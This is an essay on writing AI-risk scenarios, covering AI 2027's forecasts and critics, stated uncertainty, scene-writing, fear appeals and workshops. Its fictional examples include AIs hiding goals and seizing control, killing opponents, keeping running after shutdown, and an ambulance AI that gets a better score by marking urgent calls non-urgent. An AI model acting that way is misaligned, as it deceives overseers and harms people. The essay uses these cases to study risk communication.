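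Lifland now thinks *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises, although critics would have called each one far-fetched. One surprise is probably enough for a short scenario, as long as the harm doesn't depend on it. In the water story, for example, a flood or a strike would work as well as the dry summer.

### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a related problem good-story bias. People form their sense of what is realistic partly from films, television and novels, which favour exciting events. They have seen many films in which heroes fight off an invasion, and few or none in which humanity dies out without warning. Bostrom suggested giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. This might raise the estimate of the total risk, because people have been ignoring the dull ways for things to go wrong.

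The leaked memo and the committee vote in *AI 2027* make a good scene that presents the choice clearly. Good-story bias may also make the scene too easy to believe. In reality, the company might never hold a vote, and each manager might approve the next small step.

Readers wouldn't finish a boring story, so a writer can't simply follow Bostrom's advice and produce one. But it helps to ask whether each dramatic event is necessary for the harm or only for the plot. The AI reversing Martin's instruction is the most memorable moment at the lunch. A duller version, in which the company cuts one operator's job a year until none are left, could empty the same pipes. The writer could keep the reversed instruction to hold the reader's interest and have the job cuts cause most of the harm.

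### What readers took the date to mean

*AI 2027* is named for the single year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Many readers instead thought the authors expected AGI by 2027, or were even firmly predicting it.

The most likely year for an event (the mode) can be well before the median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% over later decades. This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and the forecast gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

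AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the authors' actual median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the scenario began and 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to early 2035.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as an admission of failure and reported that a White House adviser felt misled. On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph near the top of the scenario explaining that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely.

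The AI Futures Project lists articles published after the clarification, in the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and elsewhere, that implied the authors had been confident about 2027 or compared the old mode with a new median. That comparison exaggerates the change in forecast. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, and measuring from 2027 adds another year. In April 2026, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment".

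The newspapers made real errors, but AI 2027 had a year in its title and presented its authors' median forecasts much less prominently. Lifland told AXRP that the name drew more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. He also thinks it did some good, because many people correctly concluded that AGI could come soon. Both effects are plausible, and a less precise title might have caused less confusion but attracted fewer readers.

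The authors have since moved their dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Marcus's "postponed" may turn out to be as premature as the headlines he was mocking.

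### How the predictions have done

Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could check their predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated in February that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, ten real months cover about six and a half months of the story. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%.

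These averages combine very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On a standard test of fixing software bugs, the authors had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best AI scored 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on pace, including one that AI agents for everyday tasks would struggle to find users while coding agents began to transform programming.

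The overall figure also depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them into categories, raises the February result from about 65% to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, but it dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. So the rise since February isn't entirely due to faster progress.

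Lifland and colleagues also list predictions that were wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and gives them priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they think people do care more about AI than they did a year ago. Both predictions were about how people would respond to AI. This should worry someone writing about ordinary life, because a story about a family or a town consists mostly of people's responses.

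Outside evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected slower progress. *AI 2027* made the less common mistake of predicting too much progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the curve in *AI 2027* implies, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

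This record is some evidence that the authors judge technology well over a year or so, but very little evidence for the rest of the story. AI companies could earn the predicted revenue and never build a system that turns against them. The hidden goals, the committee vote and the deaths all come after the part of the scenario that the authors considered close to robust. A writer who borrows the plot of *AI 2027* shouldn't tell readers that its predictions have been coming true without saying which ones.

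### "Science fiction"

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said it stoked fear. He also thought such stories were practically marketing for AI companies, because investors fund businesses that seem about to build something world-changing. In September 2026, CityNews quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissing arguments for AI doomsday as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit.

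AI-risk scenarios are fiction in the sense that their events haven't happened, and so are the war games in which the US military rehearses a conflict over Taiwan. Kokotajlo and colleagues use that comparison to defend their scenario. They call predicting the arrival of superhuman AI an impossible task, but believe that trying makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss and lets others check later who was right. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario for similar reasons, but noted that "nobody has a crystal ball".

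The comparison with war games is fair for planners, who know they are playing one of many games. It is a weaker defence of public-facing scenarios than of the original, because a member of the public who watches a single video doesn't know it shows one of many scenarios.

Marcus also wrote that there is "some very small probability" of events going exactly as *AI 2027* describes. The same is true of any detailed story, including one in which AI cures cancer and nobody gets hurt. To show that the scenario is misleading, a critic has to dispute its general claims, such as that AI will soon speed up AI research or that developers could lose control of what they build.

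The AI Futures Project reports Peter Johnson's complaint that its model for forecasting dates assumed such steep acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The project replied that nobody should apply the trend to a sloth, since the evidence for acceleration comes from recent AI systems. But it admitted that some of its modelling was quick and dirty, and agreed to make clearer how much the results depended on its assumption about acceleration. Lifland told AXRP that critics had found real problems, which led to changes in the model, though Lifland thought one critic was too dismissive of the whole exercise.

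Most people who know the story from the 80,000 Hours video have never heard of this dispute. Critics wanted the video to explain that the dates depended heavily on the authors' own guesses, that the model's assumptions strongly influenced its results, and that many experts disagreed. In a 2025 survey, for example, 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

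Looking back on the video, the 80,000 Hours team lists "too speculative" and "fear-mongering" among the complaints in its YouTube comments, though about 97% of its ratings were likes. The team also thinks people kept watching because it was a story. A presenter can say in a few seconds that the dates are the authors' best guess and that many researchers expect AGI later, but half an hour of caveats would probably have lost most of the audience. The team's later film on superintelligence did make room for disagreement.

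Whether a story is alarmist depends on how likely its author makes the events seem. If residents face a 17% chance of a week without water, they should hear about it. An author who presented the same events as certain would be exaggerating.

### Ways of stating the uncertainty

A label is the easiest remedy. Kokotajlo and colleagues described *AI 2027* from the beginning as one of many possible futures, but people still misread it, which shows that a label has little effect when the title suggests something else. The label worked better for *AI 2040*. When Kokotajlo discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) began their list of his arguments by explaining that the plan was a proposal, not a prediction. People repeat titles and opening lines, so a writer should put the label there. A small project has no good reason to put a year in its title unless the year is the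 point.

A numerical probability is more informative than a word like "plausible", which means different things to different people. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official report that described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

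A probability helps only if readers know what it refers to. *AI 2027* treats the race ending as more likely than the slowdown. But co-author Lifland told AXRP that even if AI escaped human control, the chance of it killing all humans was below 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Few readers would guess this from the story. For a short scenario, two probabilities are usually enough, one for the general kind of harm and one for this particular route to it. The writer should also say if they are guesses.

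Bets are a more demanding version of the same idea. The AI Futures Project bet a sceptic $100 at even odds that AI would reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Readers can tell that the group thought this at least about as likely as not and was willing to risk money on it.

Sources published with a story let readers check whether each event could happen, as Merritt's list does after Audie's letter. But a well-sourced story can still be very unlikely, and the sources may worsen the conjunction fallacy by making every step seem plausible. Supplements can also make readers think the plot was derived from calculations, though some of the calculations in *AI 2027* came after the plot. Readers can better tell which parts the evidence supports if the writer separates events that have happened, events that experts expect and events that the writer invented.

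Writing several scenarios is the most thorough remedy. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* has two endings partly because a single one might have made the authors look too confident. But AI becomes superhuman at about the same time in both endings, so the second ending did nothing to prevent the misunderstanding about the date.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also varies the speed of AI progress. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings and a list of its assumptions. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, and one ending is a mild disappointment in which investors lose money and everyone else gets cheap, useful software. Good-story bias leads people to overlook futures like this. In "Take-off", AI systems run most of the world by 2030, and in one ending they assassinate political leaders. A reader who sees both scenarios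 is unlikely to mistake either for a firm prediction.

To choose the five scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether countries sign a safety treaty. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and asked outside experts for criticism. It left out one combination that it didn't consider unlikely, in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale, because policymakers have less to learn from it. This makes sense for a planning tool, but it means readers can't estimate the danger by counting the bad endings.

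A set of ten endings is too much for most members of the public, and a small project could never write them all well. It can get some of the benefit by adding a paragraph after the story about how things might have gone differently. If the percentages in the table were the writer's real estimates, the note after the birthday lunch could read:

*This story is invented. Its events have about a one in six chance of happening in this order, and that figure is a guess. A town could also lose its water in ways the story doesn't show. If the company had kept two people who could run the pumps by hand, the family would have finished the washing-up.*

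## Giving the story emotional depth and an ending

Readers can follow every step of a scenario, accept the writer's estimate of how likely it is, and still feel nothing. This often happens with general narratives, in large part because of how people write them.

### Scene and summary

A writer can tell any event as a summary or as a scene. A summary covers weeks or years in a few sentences and gives the reader a conclusion, such as "unemployment rose and many families struggled". A scene covers a few minutes in roughly real time and lets the reader see and hear what somebody in the room would. A scene about unemployment could start with a man sticking price labels on his own tools.

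Every story needs some summary to get from one scene to the next, and *AI 2027* could hardly have covered several years without it. But many general narratives are almost entirely summary. Their characters tend to stand for groups, such as "the safety team" or "China", so they have nothing personal to lose, like a flat they were about to buy.

Scenarios usually present the harm as a number, and people have trouble responding emotionally to numbers. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 than to one of 11,000. They seem to have judged the aid by the proportion of the camp it would save. By that reasoning, in a scenario where eight billion people die, any one death would seem too small to notice.

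Readers need to know what a named person wants and what is in the way. A name alone won't give the story emotional depth, because the identifiable victim effect has held up poorly.

### A takeover in which nobody has a name

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers do research projects together, wrote two stories about AI getting out of control. They wanted to raise awareness of AI safety, and explained after each story that it wasn't a prediction. One of the writers told a reader that the stories were partly inspired by the claim that *WarGames* and *The Day After* had changed Ronald Reagan's mind.

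The better-known story, *A Friendly Face*, is about a virtual assistant called Friendlyface. The safety team at MegaAI, its maker, warns that it may be hiding its real goal. The managers give the team four weeks to prove this, then release the assistant anyway. Users love it. Within a year it is effectively running the company and much of the economy, and people who resist find that it controls their bank accounts.

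The plot is clear and the company's behaviour is believable, but no character in MegaAI has a name. The staff are "the CEO", "the CFO" and "the AI safety team lead". A man who recovers from depression and a woman who saves her marriage get a sentence each. When a member of the safety team dies by suicide, the story moves straight to the media reaction, so readers never learn what the person was like or whether colleagues believed the official explanation.

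The story becomes vivid at a mountain retreat, where the managers have left their devices behind. The chief financial officer admits that Friendlyface now writes her emails, and that she reads them each morning and says "send", sometimes without recognising the recipient. She later leaves the company because she wants a job in which she can decide something, and six months later she is still unemployed. Anyone who has worked in an office can imagine this, and the story could have followed her through the whole takeover. In another scene, after an explanation of "mesa objectives", a manager asks if the AI is like a teenage daughter who behaves only while her father watches. This comparison explains the danger better than the paragraphs before it.

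Readers on the forums where the story appeared mostly liked it, but one thought it ended too quickly. Another complained, perhaps half joking, that it was impossible to tell whether the outcome was bad without knowing Friendlyface's goal. By that point, Friendlyface has had opponents jailed and has killed some of them in faked accidents. If the story had introduced one of those opponents as a character, that reader would probably have seen that the outcome was bad.

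The team's earlier story has the same strengths and faults. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that improves itself and spreads across the internet. One developer shuts down the server, looks at the log again, and sees that new results are still arriving. The moment is frightening, and readers need no technical knowledge to understand it. The economic collapse that follows is mostly summary, with blackouts, empty supermarkets and looting in a single sentence. The story also mentions reports of AI agents begging computer owners for protection, like refugees from a war. A writer could build a vignette around one person at a kitchen table deciding whether to let an agent onto their computer.

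The same story can affect someone differently in another medium. When Chana and Floyd announced the 80,000 Hours film of *AI 2027*, one viewer commented that watching it was more emotional than reading the scenario. The presenter's face and voice may have supplied some of the human presence that the text lacks. But the viewer was also going through the story for the second time, which could explain the difference too, and we can't tell from one comment how much each contributed.

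### Experiences and opinions

A scene shows what happened to somebody, while much of a general narrative is judgment about what happened. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar difference in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, on a subject unrelated to AI risk. An American school district was reconsidering which neighbourhoods should go to which schools, and residents were arguing bitterly about it. The researchers used language models to turn 2,480 community comments into 124 first-person stories, each combining several people's experiences.

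In a controlled experiment, researchers analysed the answers of 198 parents from across the United States. Each parent read four stories, two supporting the changes and two opposing them. The stories came in one of four versions: mainly concrete experiences, mainly opinions, an even mixture of the two, or lightly edited comments from real residents.

On five-point scales, parents who read about experiences averaged 3.72 for respect and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for parents who read opinions. The two groups were made up of different people, so these figures don't show that anyone's respect rose while reading. The kind of story didn't detectably affect how much parents changed their views on school diversity, or whether they thought about the whole community or mainly their own family. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small change of mind.

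Interviews with 21 people from the district suggest why respect does not always lead to agreement. Everyone found something familiar in the events of at least one story but disagreed sharply about what they meant. Some people with strong opinions accepted that the events were real but rejected the conclusion. One reader found the stories too generic because they could have come from any school district.

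Writers of AI scenarios should expect the same. A sceptical reader may fully believe that a character had a bad night and still blame it on budget cuts rather than AI. Still, respect and trust help a writer whose readers suspect that people who worry about AI are cranks.

### Rewriting a summary as a scene

Here is a paragraph from an imaginary general narrative:

> In the winter of 2031, the ambulance service let an AI system decide which emergency calls came first. Its developers had trained it to raise the share of urgent calls that crews reached within eight minutes. The system learned to improve this figure by marking urgent calls as non-urgent whenever no ambulance was close. The official results were the best in twenty years, so managers saw no reason to step in. By spring, about 3,100 people had died waiting, and public trust in the emergency services had collapsed.

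It is a decent paragraph. The cause is clear, and the mistake is one that real developers could make. Here is the same failure as a scene:

> Joan had moved the coffee table so the stretcher could get past. Alan lay on the carpet with his head on her cardigan, trying to tell her something that kept coming out as "Thursday".
>
> At twenty past nine she rang again. The voice was pleasant and knew her name. It said Alan was in the standard queue and somebody would call back within four hours. Joan said the other one had told her it was a stroke and an ambulance was coming. Yes, the voice said, but the category had changed at 9.06. She asked who had changed it. The category had changed at 9.06, the voice said, and was there anything else it could help with?
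>
> She hadn't driven since her cataracts. She went next door in her slippers and got Mr Bailey out of the bath, and they laid Alan in the back of his van, between the paint tins. She left the porch light on in case the ambulance came.

The rewrite makes six changes:

| Change | Summary | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Length of time | A winter | Less than an hour |
| People | Managers, the public, 3,100 dead | Joan, Alan and a neighbour |
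| What somebody could lose | Public trust | Joan's husband |
| What the system does | Marks urgent calls as non-urgent | Tells Joan that the category changed at 9.06 |
| Feeling | Trust collapses | Joan leaves the porch light on |
| Outcome | 3,100 deaths | Unknown |

The writer never mentions that Joan is frightened. Readers can work that out from the slippers, and they are more likely to feel her fear if they infer it themselves. In the As-If Machine experiments, too, the participants supplied most of the feelings themselves. Similarly, Joan moves the coffee table because she trusts the ambulance to come, so readers see her trust before she loses it, and the writer doesn't have to name it.

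Ordinary details can also inform the reader, as Audie's unusable oven does in her letter. The time 9.06 is the only clue that something other than a busy night is keeping the ambulance away. A detail that serves no purpose, such as the colour of the carpet, slows the scene down.

Because the voice on the phone is polite and evasive, readers may imagine that the system is cruel or enjoys its power, when in the summary it is only pursuing a badly chosen target. The writer can reduce this risk by keeping the voice helpful and dull, and by having it repeat a true statement instead of inventing an excuse.

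### Putting back the cause and the scale

The scene leaves out the two most important facts in the summary, because Joan doesn't know why the category changed and can't know that the same thing is happening to thousands of other people. Someone who read only her scene might blame a rude call centre, a shortage of ambulances or an ordinary computer fault.

The writer can put both facts back by following Joan a little further:

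> Cars blocked the hospital entrance. A porter who had run out of wheelchairs told Joan that Alan was the ninth patient that night to arrive on somebody's back seat or in a van. A new poster by the lift thanked the ambulance service for its fastest winter in twenty years. By the spring, about 3,100 people had died waiting for ambulances. The system had taken them off the urgent list because no crew could reach them within eight minutes, and late arrivals lowered its score.

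The porter's joke gives the cause in words he would use. He doesn't know how the system was trained, but he has seen the poster and the people coming in by car, and he can connect the two. Nine arrivals is a number small enough for readers to picture. The writer returns to summary only after this, for two sentences, when readers can understand 3,100 as that many evenings like Joan's.

A general narrative can use the same method in reverse. When its AI systems arrange their peace treaty, *AI 2027* could pause for a page to show a soldier's mother hearing the good news on the radio. Readers who know what the treaty really is would understand her relief better than she does. The page would need no extra claims about technology and would not change the forecast.

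Joan's story is about a system that does what its developers measured rather than what they wanted. Many accounts of how people could lose control of AI begin with the same fault in a far more capable system. Readers may not make that link themselves, so a note should explain it.

### Fear and something to do about it

Most AI-risk scenarios are fear appeals. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus objects to much of the scenario but mostly approves of its aim of frightening readers. He thinks that too many people are passive about AI and that a fright might prompt them to act.

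The researcher Kim Witte offered an influential account of when frightening warnings should work. People who hear a warning first consider whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they think not, they stop listening. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything to help. Those who see a useful action tend to take it. Those who don't still want to stop feeling afraid, so they avoid the subject or decide that the warning is exaggerated. On this account, a terrifying and hopeless scenario could leave readers less willing to listen than before.

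*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the main meta-analysis, pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 SD. The effect was 0.43 SD when the message included something effective people could do, and 0.21 SD when it didn't. Fear appeals also worked better for encouraging a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than a lasting change of habit.

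These results support half of Witte's account. Offering an action roughly doubled the effect, but frightening messages without one still worked a little. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, an earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that strong fear combined with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoidance. Both findings could be correct if the same message persuades some people and makes others defensive.

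Most of this research is about health, where people can usually protect themselves. A smoker who quits reduces their own risk of cancer whatever anyone else does. Nobody can reduce their risk of an AI takeover alone. A reader who signs a petition has to hope that thousands of others sign it, that a government listens and that the resulting law works. The 0.43 SD figure is therefore probably too high for an AI scenario, even one that ends with a clear request.

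The reaction to *The Day After* also fits the theory badly, since viewers felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but more inclined to campaign against it. Perhaps they acted from duty, or found it comforting to join a campaign. So a writer shouldn't assume that readers who feel powerless will do nothing.

### Dark endings and closed ones

Several studies of climate messages have tested endings more directly, and they disagree. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer gave students articles about global warming that began identically and ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after reading the devastating ending. But *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals* (Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2020) found in three experiments that pessimistic endings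 made people see more risk. In two of the three, people also became more confident that their own actions could make a difference, which one would not expect from Witte's account.

*Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message designed to provoke negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by about 12%. None of the 11 got people to put more effort into a tedious task that funded tree planting. A frightening AI scenario might likewise spread widely without getting people to do much.

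The evidence doesn't justify a rule against dark endings. But even a pessimistic climate article leaves the future undecided, and none of these studies tested a story that ends with everyone dead. It is safer to let things go badly for the characters while leaving the outcome open for the reader.

*A Friendly Face* does roughly the opposite. It leaves out the extinction its writers believed would follow, to avoid putting readers off with gruesome detail. The story leaves open how people die, but settles almost everything else. The head of the safety team resigns in protest and warns the press, but the launch goes ahead. Lawsuits fail, a magazine investigation has little effect, and regulators get nowhere. By the end, even attacks on data centres do hardly any damage, and most of the people who still worry have given up. Each failure is plausible, but together they make resistance look pointless,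 which suits an awareness campaign less than a few deaths would have.

### From *AI 2027* to *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* lets readers choose between two endings but gives them no role in either. In the "race" ending, humanity dies. The most vivid characters in its last pages are creatures that the AI has bred from humans. In a passage Marcus quotes, the scenario compares them to corgis bred from wolves. In a memorable and horrible joke, they sit in imitation offices all day, looking at reports and approving of everything. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee makes a better decision just in time.

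In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz writes that one of the strong criticisms of the original was that it described two futures but offered no practical path to a good one. He compares the happier ending to a desperate last-minute throw in American football, which shows that winning is possible but isn't a plan.

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026 to supply that plan. The authors expect superintelligence in 2030 by default, but in the scenario the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it for ten years. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that inspectors from both sides can visit. China agrees partly because it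 is losing the race and would benefit from a tie.

In the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests. This lets readers see what good choices would lead to, which suits a recommendation, though it would be cheating in a forecast. Alexander argues that people can't picture AI going well, and hopes they will use the scenario as a minimum standard when politicians propose something else. He had been close to despair for a year or two, and describes the plan as a possible way out. He wrote parts of it, so his relief is weak evidence of how other readers will feel.

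Some readers did find *AI 2040* hopeful. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, although he doubts that it would work as written. Others find even this future bleak, and the scenario's own subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". Ramez Naam thinks its controls on computing are a recipe for authoritarianism. In the epilogue, people own shares of the galaxies, and those who were wealthy before AI can stay ahead permanently. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this lasting underclass, even though its members would be rich by today's standards. The same critic ranks the scenario among the best few per cent of futures that seem possible, and would be grateful to get it.

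Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the plan with. People who expect extinction by default will gladly accept inspectors in data centres. But inspections offer no benefit to those who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology, and Mowshowitz says they should oppose the plan. Most of the public hasn't decided which outcome to expect, so a scenario written for them can't rely on the horror of the alternative to make its good ending attractive.

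Most people probably wouldn't read the plan for encouragement, either. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A thread* couldn't work out who such scenarios are for, and thought this one too "out there" to persuade an ordinary politician. Another replied that politicians' staff might read it. A shop worker has even less connection to the plot than a politician or their staff. The plan's good news is explosive economic growth and a dividend for every citizen, which are as hard to feel as a death toll. As with bad news, a writer could show the dividend through one person, such as a woman who gives up her night shifts and finds that she can no longer sleep at night.

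### An ending for Joan

Joan's story could end with a letter of condolence written by the ambulance system, but that would chill readers and leave them with nothing else. If an engineer instead discovered the fault and repaired it overnight, readers could relax and leave the matter to engineers.

A better ending might begin with Joan asking for the record of her call. She finds the change at 9.06, with no name beside it. She shows it to the porter, who knows some of the other families, and nine of them take their records to the local health board. The story stops the evening before the board votes on whether a human dispatcher has to approve every downgrade.

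This ending doesn't depend on Alan surviving. It shows readers an action they could copy, because anyone can ask their own ambulance service whether a person checks these decisions. The action is small, one-time and directly related to the harm in the story. Social Change Lab's trial linked anger to action, and the record lets readers direct their anger at whoever chose the eight-minute target and whoever decided that nobody needed to check the downgrades.

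Extinction stories have no equally good ending. Asking about ambulances won't prevent the loss of control over a superintelligence, and a writer shouldn't hint that it will. An honest ending is less satisfying, but a character can help bring about a safety law that makes disaster less likely, and the writer can admit in a note that one law may not be enough. Promising readers that a signature will save the world would make them feel capable for a while, but it would mislead them.

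### When emotional force becomes manipulation

Some people distrust any attempt to persuade through feeling, because feelings can bypass a person's judgment. They would consider the ambulance summary honest and Joan's scene suspect.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more useful standard. Beliefs, desires and emotions can suit the facts better or worse, and manipulating someone means trying to make theirs suit the facts less well. By this standard, it is manipulative to frighten readers about a danger the writer knows is trivial, even in restrained prose, but not to frighten them about a real and serious one. Frightening them about a real danger can even correct a mistake, since someone who reads about 3,100 preventable deaths and feels nothing has not fully understood them.

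The standard is harder to apply to the future, because experts disagree about the facts. Joan's scene would be just as upsetting whether the chance of such a failure were one in a thousand or one in two. Readers can't judge the probability from their feelings, but a moving story may leave them thinking they know it. Writers therefore have a stronger duty to state a probability when a scenario is emotional than when it is dry. A writer who is uneasy about putting the number beside the scene has probably made the scene too strong for the evidence.

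A story can also manipulate readers through details that stir emotion without supporting its argument. Replacing Alan with a six-year-old girl in the ambulance story would change neither the system's fault nor the risk, but many readers would find it much harder to object. A child does belong in a story about chatbots and children. To check the ambulance story, the writer can imagine the patient as a bad-tempered man whom nobody likes. If the failure no longer seems to matter, the story depended on the victim being likeable.

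Readers also need to know whether the people in a story are real. At the end of their experiment, Overney and colleagues revealed that AI had written most of the stories. Many parents didn't mind, because the views still seemed realistic. Others were upset, and one felt "scammed" after believing that the stories were about real people. Residents of the school district were much more accepting. They knew that the stories were based on real comments and that people had checked the results, and they understood why someone had wanted a summary.

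A scenario writer can easily avoid this sense of betrayal by labelling the story as fiction at the start. Von Wendt and colleagues explained the status of *Agentic Mess* only after the last paragraph, and a reader, Stuart Armstrong, recommended putting a fiction label at the beginning. Joan's story needs one line above it saying that she is invented and, if AI helped write the scene, mentioning that too. The writer should also be careful about borrowing from real deaths, because a grieving family may recognise their son in a renamed character when they never agreed to let him serve as a warning.

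Labeling a story as fiction weakens its effect somewhat, because the label reminds readers that they can stop believing it. But a story that moves people only while they think it is true will lose its effect when they learn it isn't, and they may then distrust the next warning too.

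## Writing scenarios in a workshop

To write Joan's story, somebody has to know how an ambulance service sorts its calls, how developers train an AI system to meet a target, and what it is like to wait for help beside a person who may be dying. Few writers know all three, but a workshop can bring together people who together know them, and they can catch mistakes while the story is still easy to change.

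Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, cite research showing that experts' forecasts are prone to bias. They argue that lay people can fill some of the gaps because lay people foresee how a technology will affect everyday life. They asked 119 people in the European Union to write about 300 words each on how generative AI could harm the news five years in the future. The writers were news consumers, content creators and technology developers, and each had to choose a main character from their own group. They wrote alone in an online survey, which is cheaper than a workshop, but nobody could question a weak event in a scenario before the writer submitted it.

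Participants also learn from writing. According to *scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, people who try to turn an abstract view into specific events may find that they can't, or that two of their beliefs conflict. An organiser who also wants something to publish has to plan for that separately.

### Three formats

The 2021 AI Impacts workshop had the simplest method. It ran from 10am to about 4pm on each of two days. People discussed the project and then alternated between writing, criticising each other's vignettes and chatting. They could also come just to criticise. Kokotajlo gave examples of useful objections, such as asking whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in the story. If a writer claimed that twenty nations had promised not to build AI agents, a critic could ask why they had agreed and how the promise would work.

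In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), a writer shows a vignette to the other participants, then keeps revising it and showing it again until objections about realism die down. This is a good way to find holes in a plot, but the finished vignette may still have no characters a reader would care about.

The scenario forecasting workshop had more structure. In the first session, participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to the arrival of superintelligence. In the second, groups of three read, discussed and revised the scenarios using probability questions. Readers imagined that a scenario had come true up to a certain stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive, how likely humanity was to lose control of its future, and how likely a good future was. The third session was for open discussion and more revision.

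Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040. After reading Ben's scenario, she decides that seeing its first three stages happen would move her date only to 2038, but seeing the fourth happen would move it to 2030. The group now knows that stage four matters most to Ana's forecast, and can spend its time discussing whether that stage could happen.

Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, thought the workshop was valuable mainly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. Members of the public have probably never wanted to write a five-stage forecast, so the format might be less popular with them. Two people later ran a version for a student AI safety group, with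 two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups. They dropped the probability questions about other participants' scenarios and thought this was an improvement.

Stanford University's workshop aimed at fiction from the start. Levent (2024), in *Stories for the Future*, describes how 11 film-makers and AI researchers met for a day and a half. In a morning session, the researchers presented ideas and the film-makers discussed the difficulties of writing about AI. In the afternoon, each film-maker worked with a researcher to turn one of the researcher's papers into a scene. Nobody used AI to write. They had three and a half hours, including 80 minutes of timed exercises:

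1. The researcher explains the paper, and the pair look for its central tension (10 minutes).
2. They draw a "futures wheel", which shows the direct effects of the research on society and then the effects of those effects (10 minutes).
3. They choose one effect and list how it would change money, social roles, families, travel and entertainment (10 minutes).
4. They invent and name a person who lives in this world and is unsettled by it, and sum up that person's problem in one sentence (10 minutes).
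5. They write a three-page scene with a human character and some form of AI (40 minutes).

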